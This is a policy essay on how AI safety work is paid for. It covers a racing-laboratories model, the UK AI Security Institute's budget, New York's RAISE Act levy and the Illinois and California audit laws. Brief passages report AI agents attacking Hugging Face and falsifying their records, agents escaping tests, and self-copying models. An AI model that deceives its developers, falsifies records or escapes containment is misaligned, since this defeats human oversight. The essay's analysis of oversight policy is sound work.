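Here N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains. π is the prize's share of what they stand to gain, and κ measures how much finishing early improves the odds of winning it. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would require only 0.25%. Sharing the hazard raises the figure to 0.75%, and the contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 percentage points.

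The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One holds back | 0.06% for that laboratory, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

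The period lasts 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule. One laboratory's restraint achieves only 27% of the common rule's reduction.

Gan's results also suggest that compulsory testing could reduce risk by less than its direct effect suggests. If every laboratory had to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the race would speed up and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower that probability to 4.1%. Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and includes external audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it may lower the risk but does not slow the race.

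These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting probability of 25%, the racing laboratories require a reduction of only 1.7% a month, and the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%. The result also depends on safety research making later models less dangerous. If the laboratories learned nothing from that research, even the common rule would not slow them.

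In Gan's model, extra safety research makes the race faster. But Gan models speed rather than testing, so a compulsory test might not have the same effect, particularly if it could block a release. The model also leaves out harm to everyone outside the laboratories, so the common rule serves the laboratories' interests and not the public's.

### Software patches and outbreak reports

Some safeguards resemble vaccination much more than model testing does. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. If each infected computer would infect three others before someone cleaned it, patching two thirds of all computers against the worm would make it die out. The patch first protects the owner of the computer it is installed on, and most owners had no part in creating the flaw. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 spread through Windows computers whose owners had not installed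 a patch that Microsoft released in March. An attack that passed malicious instructions from one AI agent to another could spread in a similar way.

Subsidising users makes sense for patches. A government could pay for technical help so that small hospitals install them quickly, while the company whose product contained the flaw pays to develop the patch. But the herd immunity threshold is less reliable for patches than for diseases, because an attacker can search for unpatched machines. Each new flaw will also need its own patch.

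Disease reporting is another close parallel. In many countries doctors must report measles cases, which takes them a few minutes and mainly helps other people's patients. If each case of a disease infects three others, one initial case and four further rounds of infection produce 121 cases. Stopping the outbreak one round earlier would limit the total to 40. An early report of an AI incident could let other developers fix the same weakness before it causes more harm.

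A country that announces an outbreak may lose tourists and trade, and a developer that announces an incident may lose customers. A legal duty to report costs little compared with a large testing programme, and it can cover embarrassing incidents that members of an industry club would rather not disclose. The duty is harder to enforce for AI than for disease. Patients from a concealed outbreak may turn up at other hospitals, but an incident inside a developer's own systems may leave no trace outside the company.

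## Tax funding: the UK AI Security Institute

A government can pay for safeguards out of general taxation, as it pays for an army, so that the millions of people outside the industry who benefit from AI testing also contribute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the best-known attempt to do this for frontier AI. Although British taxpayers must fund AISI, developers have no legal duty to let it test their models.

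### What the money pays for

The UK's 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four, allocated AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Spread over three or four years, that is £60 to £80 million a year, which is consistent with the institute's own figure of about £66 million. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If that covers the same years, it raises the budget by half.

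Even before the increase, AISI had more than twenty times the annual revenue of the Frontier Model Forum. It has reported employing more than 100 technical staff, who test models for dangerous abilities and try to break their protections. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities. That count doesn't show how many the developers would have found themselves.

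Much of AISI's work is free for anyone to use. Safety non-profits around the world have adopted its evaluation software, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents results from two years of testing. The report found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

Tax money is also starting to fund incident response. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Containing such incidents is a public good, so it is well suited to tax funding.

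AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It evaluates AI systems for the federal government, reportedly on a budget of about $10 million, or about 3 cents a year for each American. AISI costs each British resident a little under £1 a year. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since other American agencies also have staff who can examine AI models. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security.

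### What donations and clubs cannot easily provide

A budget fixed for several years lets an evaluator hire permanent staff and develop tests that take a long time to build. METR had to rely on OpenAI for computing credits in the middle of an investigation, whereas AISI can plan for such costs. But public funding depends on political support, which can change. CAISI was also originally called the AI Safety Institute, and Hatheway cites industry sources who told *The New York Times* that the current administration had "sidelined" it.

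AISI also has no commercial client to lose, so its staff are paid regardless of what they find. But the government has other dealings with the companies whose models AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, for which the government is providing £100 million. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so the credits do not pay for tests of either company's models, but they still give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with both.

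The third advantage is access to secrets. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester must know which steps are difficult and what the correct answers are. Some of that knowledge is classified, and a government can give it to its own staff far more easily than to a charity or an industry club. SecurityInformed (2025) reported that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the British military. But AISI can't publish findings that would reveal the secrets, so those findings protect fewer people than an open report would.

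Tax funding has not let AISI match private salaries, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting leading technical staff. A developer that wanted to weaken AISI could do so just by offering its staff jobs, and the institute would need a much larger budget to compete.

### Developers still decide what AISI can test

From the beginning, AISI has had trouble getting access to developers' models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

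In 2026 the American government became an obstacle too. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In September AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list all the models, and acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology cannot count on any arrangement lasting.

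More money would not have solved either problem. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to unreleased models or disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that a developer will act when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Important changes to a system would trigger a new assessment. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification, pause high-risk training,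 and delay or forbid a system's deployment. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using AISI's technical evidence.

British law currently requires taxpayers to fund testing but lets developers decide whether to take part. The committee would make testing compulsory too, but the recommendations summarised by the Society for Computers & Law do not cover who would pay for the verification. The committee does say that the UK must keep resourcing its expertise. If developers hired their own verifiers, the verifiers would again have an incentive to please their clients. If the government paid, its costs would rise with every new model that a company chose to build.

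A British access law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and many developers would probably accept that to keep their customers. This condition would not help if the American government forbade a developer to share the model, or if an unreleased model in California attacked a British hospital. A legal right of access is still worth having, because a developer that wants British customers should not be able to choose whether anyone checks its claims.

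### The Alignment Project

Companies, charities and other governments contribute alongside British taxpayers to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and stay under human control. The partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and government bodies in Canada and Australia. OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million. In February 2026, AISI announced the first grant recipients and put the project's total funding at £27 million.

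OpenAI's pledge is about a fifth of that total. A company that contributes to a publicly run fund has less influence over the research than one that hires the researchers, and academics who would refuse a contract from OpenAI may accept a grant from AISI. The companies also have a selfish reason to contribute, since they need reliable systems and can use whatever the researchers publish.

But the contributions are voluntary, so the project depends on the companies' continued interest. The £27 million is also small next to what the companies spend on making their models more capable. The project pays for research, which may take years to produce a usable safeguard, so it can't replace testing the models that companies are releasing now.

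### One country's taxes and everyone's safety

When AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, the fix protects users in Brazil as much as users in Britain. British taxpayers therefore pay to protect many people who have no vote in Britain and pay no British tax.

In the five-developer example, everyone outside the developers together values the testing budget at 80 ln G million dollars. Suppose the UK accounts for 3% of that, roughly its share of the world economy. It then values testing at 2.4 ln G million dollars, and a government that cared only about its own residents would want a total budget of 2.4 million dollars. The developers already provide 4 million, so the government would add nothing.

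The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser studied a similar problem in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They found that larger NATO members tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence. A large country gains enough from defence to buy a lot even if nobody else helps. Its smaller allies are then already fairly safe and have little reason to add more, so the large country carries a disproportionate share of the cost.

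Suppose three countries value testing at 60 ln G, 30 ln G and 10 ln G million pounds, where G is the total budget in millions of pounds. If each country decides alone, the large country pays until 60/G = 1, which gives a budget of £60 million. The others would have stopped at £30 million and £10 million, so they pay nothing. The large country gets 60% of the benefit and pays the whole cost, and the budget is £40 million short of the efficient £100 million.

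Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is to split the cost of additional spending. If the medium country pays 30p of each extra pound, it wants the budget to grow until 30/G = 0.3, or G = 100. The large country paying 60p and the small one paying 10p want the same amount. It matters a great deal whether the countries split the whole budget this way or only the £40 million they add. In millions of pounds, with gains measured against what happens when each acts alone:

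| Country | Pays when acting alone | Pays if all £100m is split | Gain | Pays if only the extra £40m is split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 60 | 30.6 | 84 | 6.6 |
| Medium | 0 | 30 | −14.7 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Small | 0 | 10 | −4.9 | 4 | 1.1 |

All three countries are better off if they split only the extra spending, although the large country then pays 84% of the total. Splitting the whole budget in proportion to benefit looks fairer, but it would leave the two smaller countries worse off than if they kept free riding.

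Funding for AI testing is nearly the reverse of what this theory predicts. The United States has an economy several times the size of Britain's and is home to most of the leading developers, yet CAISI's budget is a fraction of AISI's. One likely reason is that British taxpayers get some benefits that the rest of the world does not. Their ministers hear about dangers early, including those AISI cannot publish, and the committee hopes that Britain's expertise will grow into an export industry in AI assurance. techUK, in *Budget Bytes* (2026), values AISI partly for the international influence it brings. The United States can also rely more on private evaluators and on its own companies' tests.

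Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. If they all run the same test on the same model, most of that work is wasted, though a few repetitions help catch mistakes. They could save money by dividing the work, with one institute specialising in biology and another in cyberattacks, but each would then have to trust the others' results. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four proposed guardrails include independent checks on developers but no rule for sharing the cost. Without such a rule, the offer will make it easier for other governments to leave testing to Britain.

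### Is AI safety a global public good?

A global public good, such as the eradication of smallpox, has benefits that cross borders and are open to every country. In 2025 researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other organisations considered whether to treat AI safety this way in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The idea gives rival governments a reason to cooperate, because an American test method that prevents an accident in China also protects Americans. The paper also discusses the difficulties, and there are several good reasons to doubt the idea.

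Countries can keep much of AI safety to themselves. Anyone can use a published test method, but the White House's reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic shows how a government might keep foreign testers away from a model. Some safety knowledge is also dangerous to share, because a full account of how testers got a model to explain how to make a weapon would help people who want to make one as well as other testers.

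Governments may also disagree about what they are trying to provide. One might consider a model unsafe if it criticises the country's leaders, while another might see censoring that model as the danger. They are more likely to agree on narrow goods, such as a method for testing whether a model can copy itself to other computers, or a warning that agents have escaped from a test. These can reasonably be called global public goods, but applying the term to "AI safety" as a whole hides the parts that governments would refuse to share.

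Even if the UK funded all the world's research into test methods, it would still need other governments to enforce the results, and the funding can't make a careless government do so. If one government allows a dangerous model to be released, better testing in the other ten may not protect anybody.

### Why should taxpayers pay?

British taxpayers might fairly object that American companies build the models and collect the revenue. When AISI finds a vulnerability before release, the developer gets a free security test. Industry has an interest in safeguards that others pay for. techUK, a trade association for the British technology industry, had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission and called the extra £120 million "a welcome win".

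The objection is sound for tests of a particular model, since its developer creates the risk. It is much weaker for general research and for the advice AISI gives to ministers. Britain would need to understand AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals even if no AI developer did business in the country.

The government could charge developers for the tests, but a developer that is free to refuse testing could avoid the fee by refusing. A fee would therefore work only if testing or payment were compulsory. A levy on developers, as in New York's RAISE Act, is one way to make them pay without letting them choose the evaluator.

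### Can a government do the work well?

Critics also doubt that a state body can handle frontier AI. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball argues that the range of risks is too broad for a single licensing body, and he expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on such a body. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wants private firms to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

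AISI's history gives some support to the worry about politics. In 2025 the government renamed it and refocused it on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons. That may have been the right choice, but the ministers who control its budget could just as easily steer it away from a danger that embarrassed them.

Ball's argument is about licensing, however, and AISI does not license anything. If a licensing body makes a mistake, it can keep a useful product off the market or approve a dangerous one for everybody. If AISI misses a danger, METR or a company's own staff may still find it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body without regulatory powers, because developers and the public might stop trusting it as a neutral expert if it became a regulator.

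The committee's separate regulator would address that concern but not Ball's, because the regulator could block a model's release. That power would be safer if the regulator had to publish its reasons and a developer could appeal to a court. AISI's budget also needs some protection from the ministers whose policies its findings might contradict. Parliament could set the budget for five years at a time and let AISI publish unclassified results without a minister's approval.

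## A levy on developers: New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, charges the largest AI developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering it. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, sets out the charge. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

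### Who is covered

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Only large frontier developers pay the levy, meaning those that have trained or begun training such a model and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

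The act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research.

Under the revenue threshold, a start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a dangerous model before it had any sales, and owe nothing. A bill introduced in October 2026 would change this by covering developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

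### Registration, incident reports and penalties

The Paypers reports that New York has opened an online portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. They must file a statement naming their main owners and renew it at least every two years. They must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

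These filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, the compliance lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Department staff were already working on the act. DIGIT can write rules, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

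All frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition covers only events that have injured or killed someone, or caused what the act calls catastrophic harm, such as a billion dollars of damage. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably count only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Some of the agents did falsify their records. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that a few small falsifications did not show this.

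The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report an incident and breaking the developer's own safety framework. The act sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report incidents.

A large developer that fails to register also faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus an amount equal to any levy it owes. The daily penalty alone would come to $365,000 a year, so a developer whose share of the levy was larger than that might save money by never registering.

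### An unpublished formula and a reported budget

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but section 1428 does not specify in proportion to what. As of late November 2026, a few weeks before the act takes effect, New York does not appear to have published a formula. The state's list of duties, reported in WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, states only that developers must "pay assessments". A compliance guide in the National Law Review advises planning for these payments but gives no amount.

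The size of the budget is also uncertain. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has set aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act. The Ukrainian news site gives no source for the figure and does not specify how many years it covers or how much of it the levy will recover. If six developers shared $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1.7 million.

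The department's past practice suggests that larger firms will pay more. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* describes an earlier proposal to bill cryptocurrency firms according to their size. Banks and insurers already pay the department regularly for supervising them.

### Oversight and testing have separate budgets

The levy covers the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, such as running the portal and following up incident reports. It should not cover everything DIGIT does. Hochul proposed a wider role for the office that includes online safety and AI chatbots, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). If an employee splits the week evenly between the act and chatbots, frontier developers should pay only half of that person's salary. The term "indirect costs" could lead to disputes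 over how much developers should pay towards shared offices and managers.

Most of the money for testing comes from sources other than the levy. In November 2026 the state launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, a public university, to evaluate advanced AI systems. The Paypers reports that the center has $55 million in funding. According to SUNY, the state university system, $30 million of this is from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and $25 million is SUNY's own capital investment.

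According to Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the gift pays for staff and research, while the public money is for a building and equipment. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that the center will also use Empire AI's computers.

If the gift lasts five years, it will provide $6 million a year, less than a tenth of what the UK spends on its AI Security Institute. Nobody has to renew the gift. The RAISE Act also does not require developers to give the center access to unreleased models, so the center may face the same refusals as the British institute. New York also has no equivalent of the outside audits that Illinois will require from 2027.

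The center will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The state could reasonably charge that work to the levy, because the act requires the frameworks. It would have a much weaker case for charging developers for model tests that the act does not require.

### Two ways to divide 100 million dollars

A levy could raise far more than DIGIT needs. Suppose a state used one to collect the efficient testing budget of $100 million in the five-developer example. The developers, here called A to E, have invented revenues that total $100 billion, so a levy in proportion to revenue takes 0.1% from each. The table compares this with equal shares, in millions of dollars except for revenue:

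| Developer | Revenue | Equal share | Gain or loss | Share by revenue | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | 20 | −6.3 | 50 | −36.3 |
| B | $30 billion | 20 | −6.3 | 30 | −16.3 |
| C | $15 billion | 20 | −6.3 | 15 | −1.3 |
| D | $4 billion | 20 | −6.3 | 4 | +9.7 |
| E | $1 billion | 20 | −6.3 | 1 | +12.7 |

The gains and losses are relative to voluntary funding, where the developers split a budget of $4 million. Raising the budget to $100 million is worth 4 ln 100 − 4 ln 4, or about $12.9 million, to each developer. Each also saves its $0.8 million voluntary contribution.

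The five developers together lose about $31.6 million under either method, so no way of dividing the bill could leave them all better off. That is why they would not agree to this budget. Everyone else gains about $257.5 million, roughly eight times what the developers lose.

A developer could avoid the levy by leaving the state, and it would still benefit from any published tests. Suppose each developer makes 2% of its sales in New York and keeps a fifth of that revenue as profit. D's annual profit there is then $16 million and E's is $4 million. If each developer owed an equal share of $20 million, D and E would do better to leave. The other three would then owe about $33.3 million each, still less than C's $60 million profit in New York.

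Under a levy by revenue, no developer has a reason to leave New York, because each pays 0.1% of its revenue and makes a profit there equal to 0.4% of its revenue. A pays the most, at $50 million, but would lose $200 million in profit by leaving. If A did leave, the other four would have to pay twice as much to keep the budget at $100 million.

Equal shares therefore work badly when the levy is large and the developers differ in size. At $1.7 million each, the actual levy would probably not drive out any developer with substantial sales in New York. Leaving would also be difficult, since a developer would have to stop New Yorkers from using its models and move any development work out of the state.

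### Choosing what to measure

Revenue is a sensible starting point because companies already record it and it roughly reflects their ability to pay. But New York counts the whole group's revenue when it decides who is a large frontier developer. If it used the same figure to set each developer's share of the levy, a group earning $400 billion, mostly from advertising, would pay 20 times as much as a developer earning $20 billion from AI alone, even though the smaller company might have the more dangerous model.

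Counting only revenue from frontier AI would be fairer but harder. A company that adds a model to its search engine or office software may not charge separately for it. As with capital spending, the company would also gain from a narrow definition of AI.

The state could instead measure the computing power each developer uses for training, which is closer to the source of the risk, but it would have to verify figures that only the developer and its cloud provider know. Charging each developer for the hours DIGIT spends on its incidents would penalize developers for reporting, even though it might seem the fairest option.

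Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines an annual fee to recover its supervision costs. The fee is based on each service's average monthly users in the EU, and the total charged to a company cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. The first round of fees, set in 2023, came to about €45 million.

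A company that makes a loss has no net income, so it pays nothing, however many users it has, and the others cover its share. Meta complained about this. The same cap would work badly for frontier AI, because a fast-growing developer may train one of the most capable models while making a loss.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in the EU's General Court. Meta objected to the use of the whole group's income, and TikTok argued that the Commission had counted people twice if they used both a phone and a computer. In September 2025 the court annulled the decisions setting both companies' fees because the Commission had put its method for counting users in those decisions. The Digital Services Act required it to use a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and member governments can block.

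The court left the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to correct the procedure. The companies won on how the Commission had adopted its method, but the court did not overturn the principle that platforms should pay for supervision.

New York should therefore publish its formula before it bills developers. DIGIT already has the power to make rules, and a public consultation would let developers point out problems such as double counting. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised an earlier version of the bill for giving executive agencies too much discretion. That criticism also applies when officials can choose the base of a levy themselves.

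### Is it fair to charge developers?

The best argument for the levy is that developers create the risk. If taxpayers fund the supervision, even those who never use a frontier model bear part of the cost of the developers' business as well as part of the danger. Developers did not consent to the levy, and one might object, following Nozick, that people do not owe money for benefits they never requested, such as a state office's attention. But the argument from risk does not depend on what developers gain.

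This argument supports charging a developer for inspecting its own models, but not charging a careful developer for an investigation into a careless rival. A better levy would split routine costs among all developers and bill the responsible company for a major investigation. That bill would give developers some reason to hide incidents, so New York would need to make the penalty for concealment much larger than the bill. The current maximum of $1 million for a first violation may be too low.

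How much a firm near the threshold pays depends on the formula for dividing the bill. Suppose six developers with combined revenue of $1 trillion share a $10.4 million bill, and a seventh firm joins them when its revenue reaches $501 million. The seventh firm would pay about $1.5 million, or 0.3% of its revenue, if the bill were split equally, but about $5,200 if it were split in proportion to revenue. The staff it needed to write reports would probably cost far more. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the March amendment narrowed the group of developers with extra duties by defining it by revenue instead of computing power.

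Developers may pass part of the levy on to customers, but even the 0.1% levy in the example would add at most 2 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. Making customers pay a little is also reasonable, since they benefit from the models while people who never use them share the risk.

### Can a regulator stay independent of the firms that fund it?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A few firms with a lot at stake in a rule will study its details and lobby over it, while millions of voters have too little at stake to do the same. Stigler found, for example, that American states in the early 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways faced more competition from them.

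Paying the regulator can make capture easier if a firm can take its money elsewhere. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and those banks could switch to another regulator by changing their charter. Washington Mutual alone provided between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue, according to a 2011 Senate investigation. The office repeatedly found serious problems at the bank but did little to make it fix them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

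To escape DIGIT, a developer would have to give up its business in New York rather than just choose a different regulator, which makes the threat to leave much less credible. But a levy based on revenue could make DIGIT rely on one or two companies for most of its income, as in the example, where A provides half. The state could protect the office by promising to replace a departing developer's share from general funds for a year or two.

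The act's history gives Stigler's theory mixed support. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes fierce opposition from technology lobbyists and venture capitalists, who evidently did not expect the bill to benefit them. But Hochul then negotiated changes that narrowed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she considered the original obligations too broad and not specific enough. Narrowing the bill may have been a sound judgement, a concession to industry, or some of each.

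Developers can also influence DIGIT in ways that don't involve its budget. They know more about their models than DIGIT does, and they can hire away its staff, as they can with Britain's tax-funded institute. Publishing how much each developer is charged and letting outside experts see more of the evidence would help limit developers' influence.

### The federal challenge

The levy will last only as long as the act does. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. In September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation.

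The objection has some force for reporting duties, because New York allows 72 hours to report an incident and California allows 15 days, so developers must follow different procedures for the same event. It would have more force for levies if many states adopted them. Fifty offices charging $10.4 million a year each would cost developers $520 million, and they would duplicate much of each other's work. A single federal office funded by one levy would be cheaper, but Congress has not created one.

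An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The federal government would have to win in court, or Congress would have to override the states. The levy base could also matter in court. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady*, a state tax on interstate business must be fairly apportioned and related to what the state provides. A judge might treat the levy as a regulatory fee and apply a different test. Even so, a levy based on sales in the state would be easier for New York to defend than one based on worldwide revenue.

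The act lets its other sections stand if a court strikes one down. If a court struck down only section 1428, developers would still have to publish their frameworks and report incidents, but New York's taxpayers would pay for DIGIT.

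## Compulsory audits from private firms: Illinois and California

Illinois will require the largest frontier AI developers to buy a yearly audit, but the state will not carry out the audits or pay for them. Britain similarly requires most car owners to buy a yearly roadworthiness test from a state-authorised garage. California is setting rules for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one.

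This kind of mixed provision costs taxpayers little and, unlike a club, does not let a developer opt out. But the developer is also the auditor's customer, so the auditor has a reason to please it.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act goes significantly further than the laws in California and New York because it requires an audit.

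The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as New York's RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, developers that meet both must file a disclosure statement and pay a pro rata share of the state's costs. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the thresholds, whichever is later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It can see any material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read documents on the premises and forbid it to copy them or take notes.

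Under the Illinois act, as in New York, each large developer must publish a safety framework, and an auditor checks whether the developer has followed it and met the act's related duties. The act does not require the auditor to test models, although the Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, suggests that it does. For example, if a developer commits in its framework to withhold any model that scores above 80% on a test of weapons knowledge, then releases one that scores 78%, the auditor can report full compliance without rerunning the test or asking whether 80% was too high.

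Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the act again allows redactions, so the officials who enforce the law may learn no more than the public. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

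The maximum fines are the same as New York's, and they apply whether a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework. Fining developers for breaking their frameworks gives them a reason to promise little. The act limits this by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover and by making developers publish a justification for any material change, though a framework that covers all ten subjects vaguely might still comply.

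Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the act. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that it requires a profession that does not exist. The objection has some merit, since there are few specialist evaluators and one of them, METR, refuses money from AI companies. But few people will train for a profession that has no customers. The delay until 2028 gives accounting firms and evaluators some time to hire each other's experts.

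### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which creates a category of auditors called independent verification organizations, designated by the state's Government Operations Agency as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its designation criteria and its procedures for suspending an organization that breaks the rules, so the first designations could come after that date.

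No developer has to hire one of these organizations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which speaks for the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. The state can remove auditors from the register for misconduct. Registered auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months.

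Staff also may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text lets them apply to the client as soon as the audit ends, so the hope of a job offer could still influence the report.

The three laws divide the decisions as follows:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
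|---|---|---|---|
| What is compulsory? | A yearly audit for large developers from 2028 | Nothing for developers | Registration for auditors from 2029 |
| Who pays? | The developer | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | The client may pay for the audit, and auditors pay to register |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The company, if it wants an assessment | The client, from the register |
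| Who sees the result? | The public and state officials see a redacted report | No rule on results, but the state gets a yearly report on each organization's methods and funding | The client |

As of December 2026, neither Illinois nor California yet requires any developer to be audited. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws lay the groundwork for compulsory audits and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

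### Regulatory markets

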